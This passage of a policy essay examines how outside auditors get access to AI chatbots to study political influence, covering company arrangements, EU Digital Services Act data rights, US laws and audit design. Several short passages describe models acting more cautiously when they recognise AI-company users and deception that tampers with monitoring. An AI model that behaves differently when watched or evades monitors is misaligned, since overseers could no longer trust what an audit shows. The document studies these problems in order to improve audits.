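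Agreeing on questions in advance stops an investigation from sprawling. It also prevents evaluators from searching until they find something embarrassing and then presenting it as what they had been looking for. Academics register their plans before an experiment for similar reasons, but they write those plans themselves. If a company must approve the questions, it can reject some, and readers can't tell which ones unless the evaluator says so.

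METR's other review, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on 5 November, was broader. Anthropic gave METR internal data on how fast the company's models were improving. METR estimated that progress on well-specified tasks was about twice as fast as it had been between March 2024 and October 2025. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up too.

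METR evidently could publish an unwelcome conclusion, since it also said that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. It could tell readers that the best evidence was missing. But readers cannot check the estimate. METR had seen more than they had, so their confidence in the figure depends on how much they trust METR.

Critics of the Facebook election experiments were in a stronger position. Bagchi and colleagues could challenge the finding about untrustworthy content because the original researchers had published their dates, definitions and percentages, and Meta had released a separate dataset for comparison. If the researchers had published only their conclusion, the 63 emergency changes might never have been discussed.

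### What the evaluators examine

| Arrangement | Subject | What the company can withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's embedded evaluators | Risks from its models, and whether a slowdown is real | Security-sensitive, privileged or proprietary information; whole reports by new firms until it signs them off |
| OpenAI's outside evaluators | Risks from its models, including during training | Secret details |
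| The White House accord | Whether internal safety controls work | Not specified |
| METR's review of the Hugging Face incident | One security incident, through seven questions | Passages that OpenAI redacted |
| METR's assessment of Anthropic | How fast AI research is accelerating | Evidence that could help other developers |

None of these arrangements covers political influence on users. That is understandable, because companies and governments worry more about a model that helps build a weapon or breaks into a hospital's computers than about one that agrees too readily with conservatives. But voters who read that Anthropic or OpenAI has given auditors access cannot conclude that anyone is checking how ChatGPT or Claude discusses an election.

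An embedded evaluator could study the subject, although an employee's access is not ideal for all of it. In August, researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit AI lab, reported that frontier models behave differently depending on who the user appears to be. The researchers changed only the user identity they gave the model, not the tasks. The effects were small on average, but the models were more cautious and reasoned at greater length when the user was identified as an employee of an AI company. Jacob Steinhardt, who leads Transluce, told Krywko that older models' written reasoning sometimes showed that they had recognised the person, but that this is no longer visible in newer models.

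An evaluator who asks a chatbot about abortion from a company account might get a more careful answer than a voter would, so a political evaluator inside the company would do better to study records of real conversations than to chat with the model. Chiodo wants auditors to sample a model's behaviour when it doesn't detect that it is being audited. Steinhardt objects that sampling random interactions doesn't let auditors anticipate new problems. That objection is serious when the goal is to prevent a catastrophe, but it matters less for political influence, where the main question is how the product is already affecting its users.

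### Secrets worth keeping

Companies have good reasons to keep parts of a safety evaluation private. Publishing how to get past a model's safeguards would help attackers. Publishing how a company doubled its speed of research would help its competitors do the same, which people who think AI is moving too fast should not want either. Companies can also refuse access altogether, so an evaluator who insists on publishing everything may be shown very little.

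Information that outsiders need to judge a model's risk can also be information that a company considers crucial intellectual property, a person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters. This leads to arguments and redactions. Edwards expects redactions to be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Chiodo thinks that a company that reserves the right to redact in its first proposal has already failed on safety. That seems too strong, since hardly anyone wants evaluators to publish instructions for an attack, but the company should not be the only judge of what counts as a secret.

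Control over publication can also distort the overall record, even when every published report is accurate. Suppose evaluators complete 20 reviews, eight of them unfavourable, and companies refuse to approve four of the unfavourable ones for publication. The public would see 16 reports, four of them unfavourable, so the unfavourable share would appear to be 25 percent instead of 40. A public list that included every evaluation from the day it started would at least show that four reports were missing.

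When the company redacts a report, it could mark each cut, give the reason, and let a second evaluator read the full version under the same confidentiality agreement. That evaluator could then say publicly whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusion. Readers still could not check the work themselves, but they would no longer have to rely on one group that the company had chosen. The company would lose very little, because no secret would reach a competitor unless an evaluator broke the agreement.

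The case for secrecy is much weaker in a political audit. Its main results would be figures such as the share of conversations about politics, the difference between what a chatbot tells liberals and conservatives, and the change in users' attitudes with memory switched on. None of these would help anyone train a better model or make a weapon. Timoneda has already used scripted users to compare what six systems tell liberals and conservatives, and published the results. Users' privacy is a good reason to keep conversations confidential, but not to withhold averages over thousands of people.

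A company might still object that its usage figures are proprietary, as most companies consider them to be. It might also fear bad press if its chatbot turned out to tell each political side what it wanted to hear. Anthropic has ruled out redacting a finding merely because it is unfavourable, but an unfavourable usage figure could easily count as proprietary. An evaluator studying political influence would therefore need the company to agree, before the work began, on a list of statistics it could not redact.

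## Access required by law

A company can walk away from negotiations over a list like that, but the EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) removes this option for the largest online services. The EU adopted the Act in 2022 with social networks, marketplaces and search engines in mind, and it is the only law written for recommenders that now applies to a chatbot. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission placed ChatGPT under the Act's strictest rules, which OpenAI must follow from January 2027.

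### What the Digital Services Act opens up

The strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of its population. Four of them matter to auditors:

| Rule | Who looks | At what |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment (Article 34) | The company | The risks its own service creates |
| Independent audit (Article 37) | An outside firm that the company picks and pays | Whether the company meets its duties under the Act |
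| Vetted researchers (Article 40(4)) | Researchers approved by a national regulator | Non-public data |
| Public data (Article 40(12)) | Researchers who meet lighter conditions, including those at nonprofits | Data that anyone can see on the service |

Companies must assess their risks every year and before they launch a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks, according to the law firm Slaughter and May. The risks include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, so political influence is plainly covered. But each company writes its own assessment, so OpenAI could decide that ideological mimicry isn't a serious risk, or test for it with single prompts that would miss it.

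Unlike the White House accord, the yearly audit has rules on independence. Under Article 37, the auditor can't have sold the company other services in the previous 12 months, and its fee can't depend on the result. The company must give the auditor the relevant data and answer its questions. But the auditor's job is to check compliance. It could find that OpenAI had assessed election risks diligently without itself measuring whether ChatGPT had changed anyone's politics, so researchers would have to measure that.

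### From application to data

A vetted researcher is someone whom a regulator has approved to receive non-public data for a particular project. The detailed rules took effect on 29 October 2025. As the European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) describe it, a request has six steps:

1. The researcher consults the company's catalogue of available data and applies through an online portal.
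2. The application goes to the regulator in the researcher's own country or in the country where the service has its EU base. The regulator in the service's country makes the decision either way.
3. That regulator has 80 working days to approve or refuse the application, but can take longer if it gives reasons.
4. If it approves, it sends the company a "reasoned request" that sets out the data and the conditions of access.
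5. The company provides the data, or lets the researcher analyse it in a secure environment. It can ask for changes or propose mediation, but the regulator has the last word.
6. The researcher publishes the results free of charge.

Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, decides on researchers' requests for ChatGPT data. Its *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, request only what they need, study systemic risks in the EU, and commit to publishing. *Data Access for Researchers under the Digital Services Act* (Seiling, Iglesias Keller et al., 2025) notes that applicants don't have to be European.

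These terms are better than most that researchers have negotiated. A company can't refuse a request just because the data is commercially valuable, though its value may justify tighter security. The company also can't restrict the software researchers use unless the regulator's conditions include that restriction. By contrast, the publishers suing OpenAI complained that OpenAI would not install some of their software.

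Researchers can request many kinds of data, including personalised recommendations, internal documents, and records of what individual users saw and did, according to Seiling and colleagues. The preamble to the detailed rules also mentions the results of A/B tests, in which a company randomly gives users different versions of a feature. For ChatGPT, the equivalents would be de-identified conversations linked over time, or the results of a test in which some users didn't have ChatGPT's memory feature. EU privacy law would still apply to the conversations.

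A right to data does not include a right to have an experiment run. If OpenAI never kept a holdout group of users without the memory feature, no regulator can use Article 40(4) to obtain results from one.

Companies also expect researchers to make precise requests without knowing what data the companies store, a deadlock described in *The Great Data Standoff* (Goanta, Zannettou and colleagues, 2025). According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, the industry fears "fishing expeditions", while researchers fear that having to be too precise will keep them from finding unanticipated risks. The data catalogues are meant to help, but they don't have to be complete. For political audits, the most useful entry would be a list of the company's past experiments, since a researcher who doesn't know that a holdout group exists is unlikely to ask for its records.

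### The first requests

Demand for access was high from the start. Mason Hayes & Curran's *The DSA Two Year On and What’s Next* reports that 103 researchers told the Irish regulator in a survey that they planned to make 602 requests in the first year. At the time, the regulator was responsible for 15 of the 25 services under the strictest rules.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026), in *If at first you don’t succeed*, describe their team's request for TikTok data on Romania's 2024 presidential election, in which paid influencers and political livestreams seemed to have given some candidates an unfair boost. The team applied on 28 October 2025, the day the portal opened, and received a rejection on 19 February 2026. The application had failed five of the seven conditions. The team had not proved that they were university researchers, because their documents weren't in a language the Irish regulator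 accepts.

Goanta and Iamnitchi mostly blame themselves. They wrote the application like a grant proposal, although it started a legal procedure that someone could challenge in court. They now advise applicants to involve their university's lawyers, data protection officer and security staff from the beginning. This is sensible advice, but it favours large universities. Members of the team had taken part in a pilot for this kind of request and their application still failed five conditions, so a political scientist with no legal help will probably struggle too.

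The regulators were also slow to use their powers. *Article 40(4) of the Digital Services Act*, an undated summary by the law firm Matheson written after February 2026, says that the Irish regulator had not yet sent any company a request. The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) describes a meeting with companies on 19 May to help launch the first requests, more than six months after the rules took effect.

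The request most relevant to chatbots came from AlgorithmWatch, a German nonprofit, and concerns AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that Google puts above its search results. According to *Are Google AI Overviews killing media pluralism?*, the group asked how many people still visit websites after a search and how many read the summary and stay on Google. The answers would help fill a gap in the chatbot audits, which have no good data on what people would otherwise have read. By September 2026, AlgorithmWatch was already using its vetted access for this research, according to Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*.

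AlgorithmWatch had made an earlier request on 17 February 2024, for data on the use of chatbots ahead of that June's European Parliament elections. The detailed rules arrived 20 months later, long after the elections. Even with the rules in place, a researcher can still wait the full 80 working days, or about four months, before receiving any data, so a study of an election has to begin well before the campaign.

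### Public data and the fine on X

Researchers who want public data apply to the company itself, which judges whether they qualify. Seiling and colleagues found that Snap's application form had eight questions and Meta's had 55. Some platforms rejected researchers for living outside the EU, though the Act doesn't allow this. Ulrike Klinger of the University of Amsterdam reports that platforms seem to take a very narrow view of which research purposes qualify, based on researchers' own accounts. In that small and unrepresentative sample, decisions took an average of 69 days at X, 32 at TikTok and 13 at YouTube.

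In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing such access. According to Digital Watch's *EU decision regulates researcher access to data under the DSA*, X had set restrictive conditions, delayed reviews, imposed tight quotas and blocked independent scraping. The Commission concluded that a platform can't use prices to keep researchers out, reject them for their location or affiliation, or ban scraping by contract. For researchers who qualify, the decision overrides the kind of terms American platforms enforce in the United States.

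The Commission fined X 17 months after announcing its preliminary findings in July 2024. With a delay that long, a company could probably keep researchers away from its data during an election and pay the fine later. The Commission reached similar preliminary findings against TikTok and Meta in October 2025, described in Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*.

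It is unclear how much this rule will help with ChatGPT, because conversations with it are not public the way posts on X are. Vermeulen and Lemoine say researchers will have a right to whatever is publicly accessible on ChatGPT's interface. On a generous reading, that includes the answers ChatGPT gives to any visitor, so a qualified researcher could collect them with a script despite OpenAI's terms. It is harder to argue that an answer is public if ChatGPT wrote it for one account with months of remembered conversations. No regulator or court seems to have decided either point.

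### Does the law cover the chat?

These rules cover ChatGPT as a very large online search engine. Article 3(j) defines a search engine as a service that lets people search "in principle, all websites" and returns results in any format. The European Commission's *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* describes ChatGPT as a "hybrid service" that qualifies because it answers questions partly by searching the web. *ChatGPT, Roblox Face Tough EU Rules. Implementation Is the Hard Part* (Olaizola Rosenblat, 2026) reports that OpenAI did not contest that description.

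According to Search Engine Journal, OpenAI reported that ChatGPT search averaged 159.1 million monthly users in the EU over the six months to March 2026. The figure six months earlier was 120.4 million.

The dispute is over conversations in which ChatGPT doesn't search. Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, reports Politico's reading that most of these fall outside the rules. The Act should apply when a user asks for the names of the candidates in a local election, but it may not apply if the user then talks with ChatGPT about whom to vote for.

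Before the designation, Joan Barata, a law professor quoted in *EU Weighs Regulating OpenAI's ChatGPT Under the DSA* (Jahangir, 2025), had similarly said that only some of ChatGPT's features are search in a strict sense. Article 3(q) of the Act gives this view some support. It counts people as users of a search engine when they see information the engine has indexed, and a model answering from its training data has no index.

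One of the three main arguments for a broader reading is based on function. *Between search and platform* (Lorente and Gardhouse, 2026) argues that people ask ChatGPT for information whether or not it opens a web page, and that the model's internal store of facts does roughly the job of an index. This test seems too broad, since an encyclopedia also answers questions.

Vermeulen and Lemoine rely on the Act's wording instead. Article 34 covers a service's "related systems", and the chat function could be one. The Commission also claims powers over "any related system" in its announcement. Vermeulen and Lemoine add that the designation doesn't seem to separate ChatGPT's functions. But they note that the Commission designated Snapchat for its social network, not its messaging service, which could support a narrower reading. Il Sole 24 Ore's *The EU’s move* still treats the scope as an open question.

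The practical argument for the broader reading is stronger. ChatGPT triggers searches automatically, and did so for 46 percent of queries by a 2025 estimate that Lorente and Gardhouse cite. Under the narrow reading, two people could ask the same question and the law would cover only one of the conversations. OpenAI could also shrink the law's reach by making ChatGPT search less often. The narrow reading would also exclude many of the conversations that matter most here, since a chatbot can argue about abortion for ten turns, as in Timoneda's audit, without searching.

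Even under the narrow reading, a researcher might be able to get some conversations in which ChatGPT didn't search. Finding out whether searching makes its answers more or less partisan requires a baseline of answers written without a search, so the researcher could argue that access to them is necessary.

Article 38 may help independent experimenters too. It requires very large services that use recommenders to offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Olaizola Rosenblat suggests that OpenAI might comply by letting users turn off memory and use temporary chats, although ChatGPT would still adapt to what they said within a conversation. Researchers could then randomly assign volunteers to turn memory on or off, much as Gauthier and colleagues did with X's two feeds. OpenAI could not legally remove the setting in the EU.

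The Act covers few other chatbots. ChatGPT is the first to receive a designation of its own. Google's AI Overviews are part of a search engine that the Commission had already designated. Italy's regulator asked the Commission in April to examine them, according to Reuters' *Italy’s media regulator asks EU to investigate Google AI search tools* (2026). The strictest rules don't apply to a stand-alone chatbot with fewer than 45 million EU users, regardless of how it answers voters' questions.

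### The EU's AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them, reduce their systemic risks and report serious incidents. A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, sets out how they can comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused.

The code names four risks that signatories must always consider: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over AI; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation means strategically distorting what large populations or powerful decision-makers believe or do, for example through personalised persuasion over a long conversation. This would cover a company that secretly told its chatbot to campaign for a party, but probably not a chatbot that agrees too readily with its users, because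 nobody is pursuing a strategy.

The code gives outsiders access, but only to models. Signatories must use independent evaluators before release unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find anyone qualified. After release, they must give some external evaluators free access, including to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also promise not to retaliate against evaluators who follow certain rules, and they usually can't delay publication for more than 30 working days. These protections are close to the safe harbour researchers proposed in 2024.

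Such an evaluator could measure how persuasive a model is when someone tries to use it for propaganda, but not how often ordinary users discuss politics with it. Natali Helberger, a law professor whom Jahangir interviewed, notes that the AI Act has no equivalent of the DSA's right to data for researchers. She also asks whether that right might extend to training data or model weights if a researcher needed them to identify a systemic risk.

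### State laws in the United States

No American law gives researchers a comparable right. The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which senators have introduced more than once, would have let approved researchers obtain data from social media companies, but Congress never passed it. State legislation on frontier AI has focused on catastrophic risks.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and report critical incidents to the state, normally within 15 days. It also protects whistleblowers. Developers releasing a new model must disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but they don't have to involve any. The law's definition of catastrophic risk would not cover a chatbot that shifted an election by two points. It covers only single incidents that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people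 or cause over $1 billion in damage, and in which a model helps with weapons of mass destruction, commits a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evades its developer's control.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar but requires developers to report critical incidents within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 goes further. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes it as the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. The federal FRONTIER Act is still a proposal, so it doesn't give anyone access yet.

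| Law | Who gets access | To what | About which risks | Political influence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digital Services Act | Auditors, vetted researchers and regulators | Compliance records and non-public data | Systemic risks to society | Yes |
| AI Act and its code | External evaluators and the Commission | Models | Weapons, loss of control, cyberattacks and manipulation | Only if it amounts to manipulation |
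| California's SB 53 | The state receives reports | Incidents and summaries of some risk assessments | Catastrophes | No |
| New York's RAISE Act | The state receives reports | Incidents | Catastrophes | No |
| Illinois's SB 315 | Independent auditors, from 2028 | Developers' safety measures | Severe risks from frontier models | Probably not |

An Illinois auditor could still be useful to people who study political influence, because the state will have to decide who counts as independent and what an auditor may see. A legislature could later add political influence to the subjects that audits cover, though companies would probably object that the law violated their freedom of speech.

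### The First Amendment objection

The First Amendment protects companies from being forced to speak as well as from censorship. In Zauderer v. Office of Disciplinary Counsel (1985), the Supreme Court let Ohio require lawyers to state in advertisements that clients who lost might still owe costs. Governments can compel businesses to disclose purely factual and uncontroversial information about their services, as long as the requirement is reasonable and not unduly burdensome. Courts usually apply much stricter tests to disclosure requirements that don't fit that description.

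The Supreme Court took a narrow view of "uncontroversial" in NIFLA v. Becerra (2018), when it ruled against a California law that made some pregnancy centres post notices about state-funded services, including abortion. In X Corp. v. Bonta (2024), an appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled categories such as hate speech and disinformation. The judges thought these reports would force a company to reveal its opinions on contested subjects. Weeks earlier, the same appeals court had objected to a law that made companies assess how their online services might harm children.

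An American copy of Article 34 would have the same weakness. If a state made OpenAI write a report on how ChatGPT damages political debate, the company would have to take a position on what counts as damage. A requirement to report the share of conversations that mention a candidate would be much easier to defend, since the answer is a number.

Another reply is that giving researchers access doesn't make the company say anything, because the researchers write the report. That distinction is sensible, but courts may not always accept it. In Americans for Prosperity Foundation v. Bonta (2021), the Supreme Court struck down a California rule requiring charities to give the state the names of their major donors, even though the state was supposed to keep the names confidential. The case was about freedom of association, so it doesn't settle whether a company can withhold its usage data. In Washington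 Post v. McManus (2019), an appeals court sided with newspapers against a Maryland law on online political advertisements, whose requirements included keeping records for state inspectors. The judges stressed that the law applied to the press, and did not decide whether it could apply to large social platforms.

Companies may also argue that their ranking or their chatbot's answers are protected speech. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court said that a platform is expressing itself when it selects posts according to its own content rules. It did not decide whether the same is true of feeds that respond only to users' behaviour. A chatbot whose developer trained it to be even-handed looks more like a platform applying its own rules, while one that simply mirrors its users looks more like those feeds. Even if companies won this argument, they would still have to disclose some facts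 about their business, as other protected speakers do.

Trade secrets and security are weak reasons to keep the results of political audits private, but the constitutional objection is stronger for these audits than for audits of weapons risks. An official who can demand figures on how a chatbot treats conservatives and liberals can use them to pressure its developer. That risk is plausible, given that President Trump ordered federal agencies in July 2025 to buy only language models that met the administration's standard of ideological neutrality. That December, he ordered the Commerce Department to identify state AI laws that might compel disclosures in violation of the First Amendment.

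European regulators don't have to follow American constitutional law, but they face political pressure from Washington. Digital Watch reports that a document from the Republican-led House Judiciary Committee presented the fine on X as a secret censorship ruling. Verfassungsblog's *Searching for Answers* (2026) supports designating chatbots, but warns that the Commission's cases are exposed to trade disputes because it is both a political body and the Act's enforcer.

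An American law would have a better chance in court if officials had no say over the political findings and saw them only when the public did. An independent body could approve researchers on their qualifications and data security, as the Irish regulator does, without seeing the data or judging the conclusions. The company would supply records and figures but would not have to describe its own politics.

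## How much access each audit claim needs, with a worked design

Whether an auditor's access comes from a contract or a law, someone has to decide how much to grant. Auditors tend to ask for as much as possible and companies to offer as little as possible, and until recently neither had much evidence about how much extra access helps an audit. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) studied this by simulating audits with different resources. Some audits needed access to the model's internals, while others mostly needed more queries.

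### An experiment on auditing

The simulated auditors were small neural networks, called probes, that learned to carry out an audit from examples where the researchers already knew the right answer. Goyal and colleagues varied three resources:

- access: whether a probe saw only the model's output, or also the probabilities behind it and some or all of its hidden layers (the intermediate stages of its computation)
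- data: how many queries the auditor could send, or how many recorded exchanges it could study
- compute: the size of the probe

In the fairness task, the probe estimated the difference between a model's average predictions for two groups. In the manipulation task, a dishonest developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, and the probe had to detect this. The researchers trained 3,150 small classifiers in total for these two tasks. In the lie task, the probe estimated whether a reply from one of four open-weight language models was a lie.

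| Task | More data | More compute | More access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fairness gap (change in error) | −0.04 to −0.10 | −0.02 to −0.10 | −0.01 to −0.03 |
| Manipulation (change in detection score) | Helps up to about 100 queries per model | Rarely helps | About +0.19 |
| Lies (change in detection score) | +0.17 without hidden layers, +0.06 with them | At most +0.035 | +0.13 for one hidden layer, at most +0.01 for each further one |

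A detection score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

Access mattered little for the fairness gap because the gap is a difference between two averages of the model's outputs. The auditor mainly needs enough outputs to estimate it. Access mattered a lot for manipulation, where probes given only the model's yes-or-no predictions scored 0.50 however much data or compute they had, because a false answer can look exactly like a true one.

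More data partly made up for less access in detecting lies. Probes trained on 3,000 exchanges without access to any hidden layers scored 0.90, slightly worse than the 0.92 for probes trained on 100 exchanges with access to one hidden layer. With 3,000 exchanges and one hidden layer, they scored 0.98. But the probes did much worse on kinds of lies that weren't in their training data. Even with full access and all the data, their average score fell from 0.99 to 0.67, and for some kinds of lies, more access lowered the score.

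Regulations shouldn't adopt these numbers directly. The fairness and manipulation results come from tiny models with five input features. The researchers trained the fairness probes on 1,155 models whose true gaps they could measure, but nobody has hundreds of versions of ChatGPT with known political leanings to train on. Goyal and colleagues also point out that a better method might do more with the same resources. The general finding that different audits need different things is more likely to hold up than any of the figures.

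### What a partisan gap needs

A political audit of a chatbot's answers looks most like the fairness task, though this is an inference because the experiment didn't test political bias. Both compare two averages, which in the political audit are what the chatbot tells liberals and what it tells conservatives, so asking more questions should help more than examining the model's internals.

The number of answers an auditor needs from each side is roughly:

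n = 2 × 1.96² × s² ÷ m²

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the answers' partisan scores and *m* is the margin of error. If answers on a five-point scale have a standard deviation of 1, the auditor needs about 770 answers from each side to measure the gap to within 0.1 points. Collecting that many costs little, but the questions also have to vary, because asking about gun control 770 times would only measure the gap on gun control.

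The comparison with the fairness task has two limits. "Data" in the experiment means queries that the auditor sends, not usage data, so the results don't show how to measure effects on real users. The comparison also holds only if the auditor gets the same answers as everyone else.

That assumption is often false, even when nobody is cheating. For *The Inadequacy of Offline LLM Evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) paid 800 people to paste set questions into their own ChatGPT or Gemini accounts, and put the same questions to the same models through the developers' APIs. When asked to recommend companies, the models named Tesla in 93 percent of the API answers but only 35 percent of the answers to real users. The study can't fully separate the effect of people's histories from other differences between an app and an API. Either way, an auditor who used only the API would have misjudged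 what users see.

The same method could help catch a developer that treats auditors differently. An auditor could ask a few hundred volunteers to switch memory off, paste in the audit's questions and send back the answers. If those answers differ systematically from the ones the auditor's own accounts receive, the auditor has grounds to ask why. So recruiting users could partly make up for a lack of access to the model's internals, though it would only catch discrepancies that show up in averages.

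Auditors can also get deep access that doesn't fit the question. METR's investigators worked inside OpenAI's offices after the Hugging Face incident, but according to Goyal and colleagues, they could not query the main model involved. An ordinary account with access to that model might have been more useful than on-site access for studying how it behaves.

### When black-box access is not enough

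Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is insufficient for rigorous audits. Their argument and the fairness result are mostly about different claims, so they conflict less than they seem to. An auditor who samples answers can estimate an average, or show that a failure exists by finding one, but can't show that a model never fails, however many answers they sample.

In one of their examples, an auditor wants assurance that a model won't pander to users who say they are liberal or conservative. With black-box access, the auditor can only collect responses and report that none of them looks like pandering. With white-box access, the auditor could train a classifier on the model's internal activations to tell which kind of user the model is talking to. If the classifier can't, that is stronger evidence that the model won't treat the two groups differently.

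This test would probably not clear any current chatbot. All six systems in Timoneda's audit roughly inferred users' overall politics from their views on abortion, so they almost certainly represent that information internally. But a model can represent a user's politics without tailoring its answers to them, so the auditor still has to compare answers to find out whether it does. White-box access would be more useful afterwards, for working out why a model panders and whether a fix has worked.

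### Assurance levels

Brundage and colleagues approach access from another direction, by asking how confident an audit's readers need to be. They propose four AI Assurance Levels:

| Level | Length | Main access | What auditors could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | API access to several versions of a model, some internal information | Any deliberate concealment | $300,000 to $600,000 |
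| 2, moderate | Months | Partial view of internals, safety documents, interviews across the company | Problems outside the areas they sampled, sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Years | All models' internals, continuous monitoring | Deception that involves tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, inspections of hardware and facilities | Evasion techniques that nobody has thought of | Several million dollars a year |

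They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They don't think levels 3 and 4 are feasible yet.

At higher levels, auditors mostly take less on trust. At level 1, they largely believe what the company tells them, and by level 4 they should be able to catch a company determined to deceive them. This is a sensible way to organise audits of safety practices, but it does not settle what evidence a political audit needs. The methods listed for the four levels include red-teaming, staff interviews and hardware inspections, but no experiments on users. A team could spend years at level 3, with access to every model's weights, and never find out whether a chatbot changes anyone's politics, while a university with a survey budget might find out in two months.

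Even in a political audit, if a developer runs an experiment for outside researchers, someone should check that it switched the feature off for the people it said it did. At level 2, auditors also confirm that the model they examined is the one the public gets, for example by comparing statistical signatures of the two models' outputs. An auditor studying political influence would want that check, and could get it without the rest of level 2.

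### The argument for carrying the lesson over

The case for applying the recommender research to chatbots has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The political effects of recommenders differ by platform and period, so nobody should presume that a new product has a particular effect, or none.
2. Whether an effect is amplifying or moderating depends on the baseline.
3. An auditor can observe a given baseline only with certain kinds of access.
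4. So the access an auditor gets should depend on the claim under test.

Premise 2 is arithmetic. Premise 1 is well supported, although the studies of X, TikTok, Facebook and YouTube used different methods, so some of the variation in their findings comes from the methods rather than the platforms. That doesn't justify presuming an effect, because it makes even the known cases uncertain.

The argument depends mostly on premise 3. The counterfactual bots needed real people's viewing histories, which Nielsen had. Researchers needed Twitter's own holdout group to observe people who had never had a personalised feed. Anyone with an account can see what a chatbot does with memory off, but comparing it with web search requires records of what people read when they search. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (2026) points out that nobody sees everything. A company's own staff have the deepest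 technical access, while researchers and users outside may notice behaviour that doesn't appear in controlled tests.

The conclusion also assumes that the claim is worth testing, which the premises don't establish. That depends partly on how many people ask chatbots about politics. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (Hagar, 2026) cites a September 2026 survey in which 11 percent of registered voters reported using chatbots for election information. That seems like enough to justify the cost of a few studies, given how close many elections are. Companies also make such claims themselves, and a developer that advertises an even-handed model has little ground to object when someone asks for the means to check.

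### Would a moderating finding settle it?

Outsiders would still need access to AI products even if those products turned out to have a moderating effect, as the best-known YouTube study found for YouTube. A moderating result holds for one baseline, one period and one kind of user. Researchers need access to produce that result and to check it again after the product changes. Brundage and colleagues want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when the conditions behind them no longer hold, and they list memory and personalisation among the settings that can change after an audit.

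The reply is somewhat persuasive about priorities. Auditors have limited time, and if several good studies with different baselines all found that a product makes its users' politics more moderate, it would be reasonable to audit that product less often.

### Are chatbots too different from feeds?

Only the method of choosing baselines and access carries over from audits of recommender systems to audits of chatbots, and that requires much less similarity between the products than applying the findings would. A chatbot writes its answers and a feed sorts other people's posts, so findings about one may not apply to the other. Findings about YouTube in 2023, for example, don't show what Claude does today.

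Hagar provides some evidence of this similarity. In October 2026 he ran 3,000 trials in which six current models from OpenAI and Anthropic answered questions about the US midterm elections. Each model could search, but the search tool always returned the same ten articles for a given question, so only the stored memory about the user varied. He compared each answer with the same model's answer to the same question, with the articles in the same order but no memory. As a placebo, some trials used a memory that the user kept a houseplant on their desk, and this memory had no detectable effect.

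Hagar scored the first three articles each answer cited, from −1 if all came from left-leaning publishers to 1 if all came from right-leaning ones. A one-sentence memory that the user was a Republican moved the score 0.125 to the right. A memory that the user was a Democrat moved it 0.035 to the left, which was not statistically significant. A memory naming the user's favourite publisher had a much larger effect, adding 33 to 39 percentage points to the chance that the publisher appeared among the first three sources. When the memory described someone who distrusted the mainstream media and was developing a theory about problems with the election, Claude Opus 5.5 cited an article containing misinformation or a conspiracy theory in 54 percent of answers, up from 24 percent. The OpenAI models never cited such an article.

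Whether memory amplifies partisanship also depends on the baseline. Without memory, all six models' citations leaned left, by 0.10 to 0.36. The Republican memory shifted citations toward the user's party, but on average they still leaned slightly left. For a Republican user, this is amplification compared with the same model without memory, but it also brought the citations closer to an even split between left and right.

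Hagar concludes that AI agents are closer to personalised social media feeds than to traditional search engines, which earlier audits found to personalise relatively little. This seems plausible, but the trials ran in software he controlled, with a single short memory and five questions. He says the results may not hold in commercial products, and outsiders can't fully test this because those products don't give them enough control to run the same experiment.

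### Political effects and dangerous capabilities

The third doubt is about scope. A study of how a chatbot shifts opinions across thousands of users won't show whether the same model can help someone make a pathogen. That is correct, and citing the recommender research as a reason to give biosecurity testers access to model weights overextends it. Studies of political influence measure average effects, whereas a single person's success in making a weapon could be a disaster. Biosecurity testers therefore have to search for the worst case, and may need the model's internals, or a version without safeguards, to do it.

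Access should depend on the claim, but a frontier audit could still examine both kinds. Brundage and colleagues list "emergent social phenomena" among the four categories of risk that frontier audits should cover, with addiction to AI and self-harm as examples. Political influence would fit there, although they don't name it.

Comparison with a baseline may be useful for auditing both recommender systems and AI products. A chatbot's help with a weapon, for example, has to be measured against what the same person could have done with a search engine and a library.

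### A trial of a chatbot's memory

Suppose an auditor wants to test the claim that a chatbot's memory of past conversations makes its users' political opinions more partisan over seven weeks. The auditor would recruit volunteers, randomly turn memory on for half of them and off for the other half as a baseline, and survey their opinions before and after.

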